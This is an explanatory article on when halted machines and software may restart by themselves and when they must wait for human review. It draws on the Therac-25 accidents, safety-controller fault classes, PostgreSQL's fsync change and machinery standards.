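# Halts that need human review and halts that may clear themselves in autonomous systems

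## Stops, resets and restarts: the basic terms

Many automatic and autonomous systems, including factory machines, driverless cars, medical pumps and software agents, can stop themselves when something is or may be wrong. Designers must also decide how these systems start again. A system may check itself and carry on after some stops, but must wait until a person has checked it after others. A power press with a light curtain is a simple example that introduces most of the terms used in restart rules.

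A light curtain is a pair of posts with a field of infrared beams between them. On a metal press, it stands in front of the opening where a worker feeds in the metal. When the worker's arm breaks a beam, the curtain's safety outputs switch off and the press stops. When the worker pulls the arm back, every beam reaches the receiver again, which raises the question of whether the press may restart by itself.

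Manufacturers offer light curtains with an automatic start or a restart interlock. A light-curtain manual on ManualsLib describes an automatic start, in which the curtain, once powered up, lets the machine run as soon as the field is clear. SICK's *Restart interlock* explains that the interlock keeps the machine from starting by itself after the curtain has responded, so somebody must first give a reset command, for example with a pushbutton.

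The choice depends on where a person could be when the beams are clear. If only an arm fits through the opening, clear beams mean that nobody is within reach of the tool. If a person can step through and stand behind the curtain, the beams clear while that person is still next to the tool. Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* therefore requires a restart interlock wherever a person could step behind the curtain undetected. Omron's *What is the difference between an auto reset and manual reset* similarly advises automatic reset only for guards that people cannot enter through, and manual reset for guards that they can enter through and for every emergency stop. These firms all sell the equipment, and machinery standards set the details, but the reasoning does not depend on the vendor.

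A *halt* is a stop that a system or its protective equipment imposes because something is or may be wrong. The press can halt even when nothing in it is broken. A *self-clearing halt* is one that the system may end by itself once defined checks have passed. These checks are called *re-verification*. For the press with the small opening, re-verification is little more than confirming that every beam is intact. A *latched halt* lasts until an authorised person releases it, even if its trigger has gone.

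A *reset* cancels the stop command, which permits a restart but does not cause one. A *restart* is the resumption of work. On a well-designed press, it needs its own start command, so nothing moves when a worker pushes the reset button. Everyday speech confuses the two terms, and suppliers' wording can too. Omron describes an automatic reset as one in which "the device automatically starts" when its input returns, but the device is a safety relay. Whether the press also starts depends on the wiring of the rest of the circuit.

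A halt is meant to bring about a *safe state*, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Restart rules also depend on the system being able to maintain that state until a person arrives. Suppose that the raised ram of a press stays up only while a pump runs. The press is not yet in a safe state when the ram stops moving, because the ram will sink if the pump fails. The paper also reports the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that the safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer controlling it. Switching off the press's controller, for example, may let the ram fall.

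### Faults, errors and failures

The arm in the light curtain was not a defect, but most halts of interest follow from one. Engineers describe defects and their effects using the terms fault, error and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the usual reference for these terms. It defines a *fault* as the cause, or presumed cause, of an error; an *error* as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure; and a *failure* as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. In a kitchen oven, for example, a cracked temperature probe is a fault. If the controller's memory holds a temperature of 150 degrees when the air in the oven is at 220, that value is an error. If the oven then overheats and ruins the dinner, the overheating is a failure.

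The distinction matters at restart because an error can outlast its cause. A surge on the supply line lasts a few milliseconds, but the number it altered in memory stays wrong. A check that confirms only that the supply is steady will miss the altered number.

These terms do not have fixed meanings. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a fault as an inability to perform as required, due to an internal state, and adds that it results from a failure. This reverses the order in Avižienis and colleagues. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that the terms vary across standards and domains, and follows a standard with yet another order, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. Two firms can therefore agree to "clear the fault before restart"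 when one means removing the cause and the other means getting the machine able to run. The order in Avižienis and colleagues suits restart rules best because it separates the cause from its effects.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A *transient fault* disappears without intervention, according to Electropedia's *transient fault* (2015). *Fault Tolerance*, a set of university lecture notes by Kuz and Heiser (2020), gives the example of a bird flying through a microwave link. A *persistent fault*, such as a burnt-out chip, remains until an intervention such as maintenance or modification removes it, according to Electropedia's *permanent fault* (2015). An *intermittent fault* falls between the two and comes and goes irregularly, like the fault caused by a loose contact in a table lamp.

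An intermittent fault that is temporarily inactive looks the same as a transient fault that has ended. The only way to tell them apart is to check the record of how often the fault has occurred. A self-clearing halt therefore normally needs a *retry limit*, the number of automatic restarts allowed in a given time before the halt becomes latched.

Confusing two meanings of "intermittent" can be dangerous. Avižienis and colleagues write that intermittent faults do not require the system to isolate the faulty part, and that if an error recurs, the fault was not intermittent. They use the word for both passing physical disturbances and software faults that engineers cannot reproduce at will. In a workshop, the same word means a loose wire, so workshop rules that copied their advice would permit restarts with a loose wire in the safety circuit.

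Khlaaf writes that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar can remove. Restarting a program clears its errors but leaves the fault in place. Kuz and Heiser note that this may be enough if a rare combination of circumstances triggered the fault, but otherwise the system may fail again at the same point and need outside help. The course slides in NC State's *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems* list "Restart and hope it doesn't happen again?" among the possible responses to a fault.

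### Integrity faults and availability faults

For restart rules, knowing what the system can still rely on during or after a fault is usually more useful than knowing how long the fault lasts.

An *integrity fault* makes the system's data, logic, physical condition or protective equipment untrustworthy. Examples are a corrupted table of stopping distances, a cracked press frame, or a light curtain whose output has stuck in the "clear" position. In an *availability fault*, a resource, signal or response is missing or late, but what remains is still trustworthy. A mild example, from Rutgers lecture slides, is a network message that times out and then succeeds on the second attempt. The names come from two of the attributes that Avižienis and colleagues assign to dependable systems: integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system, including damage, and availability, readiness for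 correct service.

Integrity faults usually need inspection because a self-check relies on the same data, logic and sensors that are in doubt. A controller with a corrupted table of stopping distances can compare the press with the table, find that they agree, and pass itself. Somebody has to check the table against independent evidence, such as a gauge measurement or a known good copy. Availability faults do not usually have this problem. When compressed air returns to the press, a pressure sensor that nobody has reason to doubt detects it, and the controller can act on the reading.

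This gives a starting rule: a halt should latch after an integrity fault, but may clear itself after an availability fault, once re-verification is complete. The rule does not depend on how long the fault lasts. A severed data cable is a persistent fault that someone must repair, but once messages flow again, the system may well be fit to resume without further inspection. A stray particle that flips a bit in memory causes a transient fault, but the halt should still latch because the fault affects integrity.

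Memory with an error-correcting code can repair a flipped bit immediately, without a technician. The system still needs to count these repairs, because Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking errors in this way can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the redundancy that makes the repairs possible.

A component that has stopped sending may have briefly lost power, or it may have crashed because its memory is corrupt, and the two look alike from outside. An intruder may also have cut the signal on purpose, in which case the intrusion is a more serious problem than the missing signal. A designer who treats every missing message as an availability problem assumes that the rest of the system is sound, which still needs to be shown.

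A halt should clear itself only if the equipment is trustworthy and can detect the condition that makes restarting dangerous. A press's light curtain cannot detect a person who has stepped through the beams and is standing behind them. The halt must therefore latch, even though no data are corrupt and every part of the press works.

### Wrong restarts and unnecessary holds

A restart rule can fail in two ways. In a *wrong restart*, the system resumes while the fault or its danger is still present. In an *unnecessary hold*, the system stays stopped for review even though the fault has gone and restarting would be safe.

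At the press, a wrong restart and an unnecessary hold affect different people. A wrong restart can injure the worker beside the tool, who may lose a hand and seldom had any part in choosing the rule. An unnecessary hold costs the owner lost output and the wages of whoever walks over to press the button. The British safety regulator, HSE, firmly sides with the worker. In *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures*, it discusses guards that unlock only once the machine has stopped moving, and warns that if a person's whole body has to enter, the risk of a restart with somebody in the danger area "is not entirely avoided". Its remedy is to lock off the isolator, the switch that cuts the machine's power, which slows every entry, including the many in which nothing would have happened.

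Fault detection involves a similar pair of mistakes. NC State distinguishes the false positive, in which a safety test marks a safe system as possibly unsafe, from the false negative, in which an unsafe system passes. Moving the line between "safe" and "maybe unsafe" reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a better test reduces both. The same holds for re-verification. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict, so designers have to trade them off.

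The right balance between wrong restarts and unnecessary holds depends on the severity of the failure. The same paper defines a minor failure as one whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and a catastrophic failure as one whose harm is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. A wrong restart of a music player is minor, so holding it for human review would be unreasonable. If the press restarts wrongly, a worker could lose a hand, which outweighs the inconvenience of a great many manual resets. Holds can also reduce safety. A worker who must press the reset button forty times a shift has a strong incentive to start pressing it without looking, and the latched halt then protects nobody. In some systems, such as a ventilator, the hold itself can injure the person the halt was supposed to protect.

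### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Everything so far assumes that stopping is safe, which is normally true for a press but not for an aircraft in flight. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a safe state, and *fail-operational* if it must keep working despite the fault. NC State calls the second "much harder to provide", because something has to go on doing the work.

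Stolte and colleagues found that writers on automated driving used these words loosely, often without defining them, so they define them exactly. They give the system a value *o(f)* for each combination of faults *f*. The value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function (fail-safe), and −1 otherwise (fail-unsafe). Where the value is 1, they compare the available performance with the nominal performance, the level expected of a fault-free system. The system is fail-operational if its available performance is at least nominal, and *fail-degraded* if it is lower, like a car that can still drive home at reduced speed with a damaged engine.

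Labels such as "fail-safe" apply to a system under a particular combination of faults, not to the system alone. A single combination that the designers have not covered invalidates the claim that the whole system is fail-safe. Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least".

The label "fail-safe" also does not specify how the system may start again. Two German textbooks cited in the same paper, one by Reif and one by Schäuffele and Zurawka, include a latch in their definitions, meaning that the system must stay in its safe state until some additional measure is taken, such as an external reset. The definition that Stolte and colleagues propose has no such condition. A buyer therefore has to ask the supplier of a "fail-safe" machine whether its halts latch.

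Coming to a stop does not guarantee a safe state either. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same authors, in which a remotely driven car loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The simulation varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. Under its assumptions, the authors judged that straight-line braking can be unsafe. For the same reason, the *minimal risk condition*, the stopped state that a driverless vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue its trip, is not automatically safe.

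A system can keep working because a faulty part of it is able to stop. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with a steer-by-wire car, in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the wheels with no mechanical linkage to the driver. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism forces it into a state in which it applies no torque, which makes motor A fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply the full range of torque that the steering requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational; if B can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The halt of motor A can therefore stay latched until a mechanic has inspected the motor, while the car keeps driving. Whoever writes the restart rule has to specify whether it applies to the motor or the car.

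## How to decide whether a fault may clear itself

The rule that integrity faults latch and availability faults may clear themselves is only a first guess, because either kind can cause the same symptom, such as a missing signal. Designers therefore have to work out what each detectable fault could mean and decide, before the system enters service, whether the halt latches.

### The sorting questions

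The following six questions, asked in order, sort most faults into those that may clear themselves and those that need human review. They come from accidents and from design decisions that engineers later reversed, not from any single standard.

1. Is the cause known? If not, the halt latches.
2. Can the system observe that the cause has gone? If not, the halt latches.
3. Is the part that does the checking free of the fault? If it is not, or if nobody can tell, the halt latches.
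4. Can the system still trust its stored state? If not, the halt latches, unless the system can rebuild that state from a copy that the fault could not have reached.
5. Does each retry add damage or destroy evidence? If so, the halt latches the first time.
6. Could a restart put a person in danger? If so, the halt latches, unless the system can reliably detect that everybody is clear.

One answer that calls for latching is enough to make the fault latch, whatever the other five answers are. Asking the questions in order saves work because an early answer can make a later question impossible to answer. For example, if nobody knows the cause, nobody can say what the system should check to confirm that the cause has gone.

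The cause of a fault is known well enough, even without a full diagnosis, if the fault code points to a short list of causes, the designers have examined all of them, and they all clear in the same way. A packing line that stops because its air pressure has fallen below a set value meets this test, whether the compressor tripped or somebody left a valve open, but a controller that stops with a code meaning only "unexpected value" does not. If a fault fits none of the listed causes, the cautious default is for the system to stay stopped.

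Before clearing a fault, the system has to observe the cause itself, because the symptom can disappear while the cause remains. For example, a motor that overheated because a bearing is seizing will cool down if left alone. Its temperature sensor will then read normal, even though the bearing is still failing.

If a fault could have affected the sensor, processor, clock or program that checks whether it has cleared, the system needs evidence from another source, such as a second sensor that works on a different principle. Stored state, such as recipes, counters, positions and half-finished transactions, can outlast a halt, and a system that cannot verify it has to load a good copy or wait for somebody who can verify it.

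Some retries can do more harm than others. Sending a network message again is usually harmless. Relighting a gas burner that failed to ignite adds more gas to the unburned gas already in the chamber, unless the system purges the chamber first. Rebooting a crashed computer can erase the memory contents that would have shown why it crashed.

Danger to people comes last because it can require a latch even when every technical answer favors letting the fault clear itself, as with the press that has a worker behind its light curtain.

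### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and other documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In *Medical Devices*, a later retelling, Leveson adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and checked the software is only partial.

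The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam of about 100 times the usual current at a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-ray beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient unfiltered and concentrated. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left most of that protection to software in the Therac-25.

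When the software detected an error during treatment, it could stop the machine in two ways. A *treatment suspend* required a complete reset. After a *treatment pause*, the operator could resume treatment with the previous settings by pressing a single key, "P" for "proceed". The machine allowed this up to five times before it suspended treatment.

A person ended each pause, so it was not strictly a self-clearing halt. But that person sat outside a shielded room, looking at a code number on a screen, and could press the key without inspecting anything, so the halt received neither a proper re-verification nor a proper review.

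AECL had a practical reason for the pause. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the beam was regularly a little "out of tune", and each time the software stopped the treatment. The software therefore might allow a retry if the measured dose was slightly off or if the machine measured hardly any beam, and it shut down fully if the intensity was very different from the prescription. It thus treated a reading near zero as a minor problem, even though the cause could be a failed instrument rather than a weak beam.

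*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, reports that a therapist at one clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If each had required a five-minute reset, the resets would have taken more than three hours. Some messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator later testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

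#### Hamilton, July 1985

On 26 July 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine shut down after five seconds with an "H-tilt" error, a reading of "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed "P" to resume, as was standard practice, and did so four times in all. Each time, the machine shut down again and the display showed no dose. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

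An AECL technician later estimated that the woman had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy found that, had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the overexposure.

The pause fails nearly every test in this section for a fault that may clear itself. The operator did not know the cause, and the display wrongly reported "no dose". Each retry could deliver another dose, endangering the person under the beam.

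AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a transient failure in a microswitch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think that software was probably to blame. They add that engineers can always attribute a software error to a transient hardware failure, because the program reads sensors and commands actuators, and without detailed records nobody can tell afterwards whether the software or the hardware failed. Without those records, calling the fault transient is a guess about its cause, so the halt should stay latched.

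Canada's radiation regulator asked that a dose-rate malfunction end in a suspend, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. This left dose faults in the wrong class and only reduced how often an operator could press "P" after one.

#### Tyler, March and April 1986

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the entry and turned on the beam. The machine paused treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P", and the machine stopped again with the same message.

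The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to fetch help when the second exposure hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died of complications five months later.

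The clinic shut the machine down for testing the next day. Two AECL engineers ran it for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and one of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. An independent firm looked for an electrical fault and found none. The hospital's physicist found the calibration satisfactory, and the machine went back into service on 7 April. On 11 April the same operator made and corrected the same typing error with another patient. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the patient died on 1 May.

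The physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done, and found that fast editing triggered the fault. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the command line within that time, the software moved the turntable to suit the new mode but left other beam settings as they were for the old one. Leveson and Turner explain that the display showed too low a dose because the intense beam saturated the chambers that measured it.

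#### What the pause contributed

A latched halt would not have prevented any of these accidents, because the first exposure always came before the first halt. But the pause made the injuries worse by letting operators resume treatment. The clearest figures come from an accident in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. A different software error let the beam come on with the turntable in a position that left no dose chamber in the beam's path. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P" once, which started a second exposure. AECL's preliminary measurements gave 4,000 to 5,000 rads for each exposure, about fifty times the 86 prescribed, so the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 in total.

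The limit of three retries would have made no difference at Tyler or Yakima, where the operators pressed "P" at most once. A stricter class of halt would not have helped the second Tyler patient either, because his treatment stopped after a single exposure. In his case, the mistaken restart was the machine's return to service four days earlier, after engineers and a physicist had examined it.

The Yakima error also shows that the check itself can contain a fault. The software used a one-byte counter to determine whether to verify the turntable's position. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, and since a byte can't hold a number above 255, the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. Zero meant that no verification was necessary, and the operator happened to give the "set" command when the counter was at zero.

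#### The reclassification

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan of correction. Under AECL's first plan, in June, all 64 numbered malfunctions would suspend treatment. A later version would only pause treatment for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions. The FDA objected in December that these were faults of the dose-measuring system, and therefore safety interlocks, so they had to suspend treatment. AECL agreed within two weeks. Under the final plan, of July 1987, every interruption related to dose measurement suspended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings before restarting.

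The plan also added protection that did not depend on the software, including a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable. The older Therac-20 had already shown the value of such protection. Leveson and Turner describe a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago that blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students were using it. A physicist eventually traced the trips to the same editing error that had killed patients in Tyler. The stops had seemed like a nuisance, but they were the protective circuits keeping the beam off.

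### A late safety task

The Therac's low reading looked like an availability fault, a beam that had failed to arrive, but it hid an integrity fault. The distinction is harder to apply to industrial safety controllers, where the fault really is one of timing.

A safety controller is an industrial computer that runs protective functions, such as reading a light curtain and switching off a press. Its safety program runs at fixed intervals, and a timer called a *watchdog* limits how long each run may take. Rockwell Automation (2024) specifies in its manual for GuardLogix 5570 controllers that a run which exceeds the limit causes a "nonrecoverable safety fault", and that the outputs then switch off. Yet nothing appears to be corrupt when a result is merely late, and the next one may well be on time.

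One reason to latch the fault is that a late run can delay the controller's response. According to the same manual, the controller responds to a change at an input within the interval between runs plus the watchdog limit. If the interval is 20 milliseconds and the limit is 15, the press's designers can count on a response within 35 milliseconds, and they place the light curtain far enough from the tool for the press to stop before a hand arrives. If a run takes longer than the limit, that distance may be too short. Another reason is that the timer doesn't show why the run was late. The processor may have been briefly overloaded, the program may be stuck in a loop, or the hardware may be failing.

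The late part is therefore the protective equipment itself, and a fault that makes protective equipment untrustworthy is by definition an integrity fault. The rule still holds as long as the designer checks what is late, because a late safety program may injure somebody's hand so badly that they lose it, while a late message from a stock database may delay a factory by a few seconds.

Rockwell sorts the faults of these systems into three classes. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Faults* describes them as follows:

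| Fault class | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrecoverable controller fault | The safety program and the ordinary control program | Somebody downloads the application again |
| Nonrecoverable safety fault, including a watchdog timeout | The safety program; ordinary control can continue if a fault-handling routine deals with the fault | Somebody clears the fault, or in some cases downloads the application again |
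| Recoverable safety fault | Nothing, if the safety program's own fault handler clears it; otherwise the safety program | The handler clears it, or the safety program stops and its outputs go to the safe state |

"Nonrecoverable" thus means that the safety program cannot clear the fault itself, though a person can, which makes it a latched halt. Rockwell Automation's *Fault in standard control or safety task* describes how the user confirms that the fault should be cleared and the safety application then reinitialises. If the controller is in its running mode, the safety program starts executing again at once. Because the reset also restarts the program in that mode, the builder of the press still has to make sure that the ram waits for its own start command.

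Rockwell also lets ordinary control continue after a safety fault, but warns that overriding the fault does not clear it. The owner has to prove to the certifying agency that the system can still operate safely. Even for recoverable faults, which a program may clear without stopping, Rockwell advises changing the code where possible, because these faults are a sign that the program doesn't guard against invalid data.

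This caution can cause unnecessary holds. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5580 Controller with V31 through V32 Firmware* (2021) warned customers that a firmware anomaly could set off a major nonrecoverable safety fault if something interrupted an engineer editing the program on a running system. If nothing else was wrong, the system did not need to stay stopped. But the controller cannot rule out other faults, and the manufacturer can fix the anomaly without relaxing the requirement for human review of major nonrecoverable faults.

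### A failed disk write

PostgreSQL's developers had treated a failed disk write as an availability fault, so the database retried it. In 2018, they found that on some operating systems it was an integrity fault and should stop the server.

A database such as PostgreSQL records each change in a log before it alters its main data files. The altered data first sit in the operating system's memory. From time to time the database makes a *checkpoint* by calling a function named fsync, which tells the operating system to write that data to disk. Once the checkpoint succeeds, the database no longer needs the older part of the log and can reuse its space.

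When fsync reported a failed write, PostgreSQL used to keep running and retry at a later checkpoint. *PANIC on fsync() failure* (Munro, 2018), the message that announced the end of this behavior, explains why retrying was unsafe. After a failed write, some operating systems discard the unsaved data, so the next call to fsync has nothing left to write and can report success. The checkpoint then completes, and the database recycles the log that held the last good copy of the change.

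Here the retry was supposed to verify that the fault had cleared, but the fault had made that check meaningless. *Fsync Errors*, a page of research notes on the problem, says that PostgreSQL wrongly assumed a successful fsync meant all of a file's data were on the disk. The first error message was the only evidence that some data were not, and PostgreSQL lost that evidence when it retried.

In *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, Ringer proposed that the database should "panic", meaning crash on purpose, at the first failure. The first reply was "Surely you jest." But PostgreSQL already panicked when a write to its log failed, which made Ringer's case stronger than it sounded. The developers extended the same response to the main data files, and the change reached users in the releases of 14 February 2019, according to Percona's *PostgreSQL fsync Failure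 Fixed* (2019).

Crashing works because the server can rebuild the lost changes from its log. According to *All your GUCs in a row*, a guide to the database's settings, the log still describes those changes because the interrupted checkpoint never finished. When the server recovers, it replays the log from the last completed checkpoint.

The starting rule needs amending because a failed flush is an integrity fault, but nobody has to repair the data by hand. The server discards the state that may be corrupt and rebuilds it from a copy the fault did not affect. An integrity fault may therefore clear itself if such a copy exists and the rebuilding does not rely on the suspect part. The Therac-25 could not recover this way, because no stored record can undo a dose of radiation. Even when the server can rebuild its data, the log does not repair the disk, and somebody should still find out why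 the write failed.

The same fault can also need different treatment on different systems. Munro's message describes a setting, data_sync_retry, that restores the old behaviour for operating systems that keep unsaved data after a failure. On those systems, a later attempt is a reliable test because it succeeds if the error was transient and keeps failing if the error is permanent. The setting is off by default, so an administrator who wants retries has to know which kind of operating system the database runs on.

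### Weighing a wrong restart against the wait

Faults that pass the sorting questions may still not be worth restarting from automatically, because no check is perfect. A short calculation helps with these. Let *p* be the chance that the fault persists after the checks have passed, *H* the harm of a wrong restart, and *W* the cost of waiting for a person. An automatic restart has an expected cost of *p* times *H*. Waiting costs *W*, if the reviewer always gets it right. The system should resume automatically only if

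*p* × *H* < *W*.

Suppose a machine halts 1,000 times for the same kind of fault and checks itself after each halt. The fault is still present in 200 of these checks (20%). The check detects 90% of persisting faults, so it misses 20. It never reports a fault that has cleared, so the machine also passes the other 800 checks. The fault is therefore still present in 20 of the 820 passes, which makes *p* 20/820, or about 2.4%.

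In general, if *q* is the chance that the fault persists before the check and *d* is the share of persisting faults that the check catches, then

*p* = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)].

With *p* at 2.4%, the balance tips when a wrong restart is 41 times as costly as the wait. If it costs £100 to have a technician walk over and look, the machine should restart by itself only if the harm is below £4,100:

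| Consequence of a wrong restart | *H* | *p* × *H* | Decision when *W* is £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoiled batch | £1,000 | £24 | Resume automatically |
| A broken gearbox | £10,000 | £244 | Wait for a person |
| A lost hand, if priced at a million | £1,000,000 | £24,390 | Wait for a person |

For the gearbox, a better check that caught a little over 96% of persisting faults would bring *p* below 1% and make an automatic restart worthwhile. For the hand, the check could miss no more than about 4 persisting faults in 10,000, and few designers could show that theirs is that good. Readers may dispute the value assigned to the hand, but any figure that a reasonable person would accept leads to the same decision.

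The share of halts that involve a persisting fault matters as much as the quality of the check. If that share were only 2%, the same 90% check would reduce *p* to 0.2%, and the tipping point would rise to 491 times *W*. If it were half, *p* would be 9% and the tipping point only 11 times *W*. A real check will also reject some faults that have cleared. If it rejected one in ten of them, *p* would rise slightly, to 2.7%, and 80 in every 1,000 halts would lead to an unnecessary hold.

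All of this assumes that the 90% applies to the faults that matter. The Therac-25's dose chambers may have been good at detecting a slightly weak beam, but at Tyler they read low when the beam was far too strong. For a fault like that, *d* is zero, so passing the check provides no evidence and *p* equals *q*.

#### When the reviewer also errs

The comparison so far has assumed that human review catches every persisting fault. Suppose instead that the technician misses 30% of the persisting faults that the automatic check has missed. Waiting then costs *W* plus 30% of *p* × *H*, because some wrong restarts still happen. The machine should resume automatically if 70% of *p* × *H* is less than *W*, which means that *H* must exceed about 59 times *W*, rather than 41 times, to justify waiting. This changes the decision when a wrong restart costs £5,000 and waiting for review costs £100. A perfect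 reviewer would prevent £122 of expected harm, so the machine should wait, but this technician would prevent only £85, so it should resume automatically.

The rule compares only automatic restart and waiting for review, and both may be unacceptable. If the reviewer catches nothing, waiting achieves nothing, so the rule favours automatic restart however severe the harm. When *H* is a lost hand, review by the fallible technician still leaves an expected harm of about £7,300 at each halt, so neither option is acceptable. The owner then has to improve the review, add a safeguard that works independently of it, or take the machine out of service.

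Reviewers are especially likely to miss a fault if they rely on the same evidence as the automatic check. The operators of the Therac-25 read the dose from the same chambers as the software. The engineers who came to Tyler had more time and better instruments, but they missed the fault too, because they did not know that they had to type fast to trigger it.

#### Where the numbers come from

The rule is easy to abuse because *p* is usually the least certain number in it and the easiest to make small. In 1983, AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy". Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure, and the analysis had left out programming errors. With that figure as *p* and *W* at £100, the rule would allow the machine to restart by itself as long as the harm stayed below ten trillion pounds.

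Working backwards is safer. The owner can divide *W* by *H* to find the largest *p* that would justify an automatic restart, then ask what evidence could show that the real *p* is lower. If a wrong restart is 10,000 times as bad as the wait, *p* has to be below one in 10,000. A standard statistical rule of thumb is that *n* trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. The owner would therefore need about 30,000 restarts after a passed check, all under realistic conditions and none wrong. The 41-to-1 case would need about 120.

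*W* needs the same scrutiny, and it has to include any harm the stop itself does. Frequent halts increase the total loss from waiting and tempt the owner to move faults into the self-clearing class, as AECL did with a beam that kept drifting out of tune. Repairing whatever causes the halts is often better in the long run.

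## Reset and restart rules for machines and robots

Builders of industrial machines seldom have to decide from scratch between risking a wrong restart and making the machine wait, because published standards settle much of that choice. One set of rules covers what happens to power and motion when a machine halts, and another covers who or what may end the halt.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

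| Stop category | While the machine is stopping | Once it stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts or mechanical brakes stop it | Power is off |
| 1 | The motors keep their power and slow the machine in a controlled way | The control cuts the power |
| 2 | The motors keep their power and slow the machine in a controlled way | Power stays on, and the motors can hold the machine in position |

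In a category 0 stop, a robot arm's brakes clamp its joints, and the arm may stop off its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path and then lose power. A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way, but the motors keep holding it in place, so it can continue from there almost immediately.

Motor drives offer matching functions called safe torque off, safe stop 1 and safe stop 2. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019) give example circuits for these functions in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, but warn that the examples assume the machine is safe once the drive has no power. An arm holding a heavy part overhead may also need a mechanical brake.

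A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could move the machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, therefore requires a normal stop to end with the power to the motors cut off. It permits an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, but only if the control monitors and maintains the standstill. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. The safety manual from the controller maker ABB also links its emergency-stop software to category 2, so a builder should take the category from the standard rather than the software.

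The stop category does not determine how the halt ends. A category 0 stop can clear itself, and a category 2 stop can latch.

### The manual reset

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that protect people. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), does not specify which protective functions a particular machine needs. A risk assessment, or a standard for that type of machine, decides whether a halt needs a manual reset. ISO 13849-1 then governs how the reset has to work:

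1. A person must operate a separate device, such as a pushbutton. Closing a gate is not enough, because people close gates without thinking about a restart.
2. The action must be deliberate. A collar around the button, for example, keeps a passing elbow from pressing it.
3. All safety functions and safeguards must be working. If a gate is open or a light curtain has failed, the control ignores the button.
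4. The reset must not cause motion or a hazard.
5. The device must be outside the danger zone, in a place from which the person can see that nobody is inside.
6. The control must respond to a change in the button's signal, so that a button stuck down does not count as a reset.

The documentation for PLCnext, a control platform from the German firm Phoenix Contact, sets out most of these requirements as they stood in the previous edition. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reviewed the new edition in *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). The review describes the requirements for special functions such as manual reset as familiar, with a clarification about the signal.

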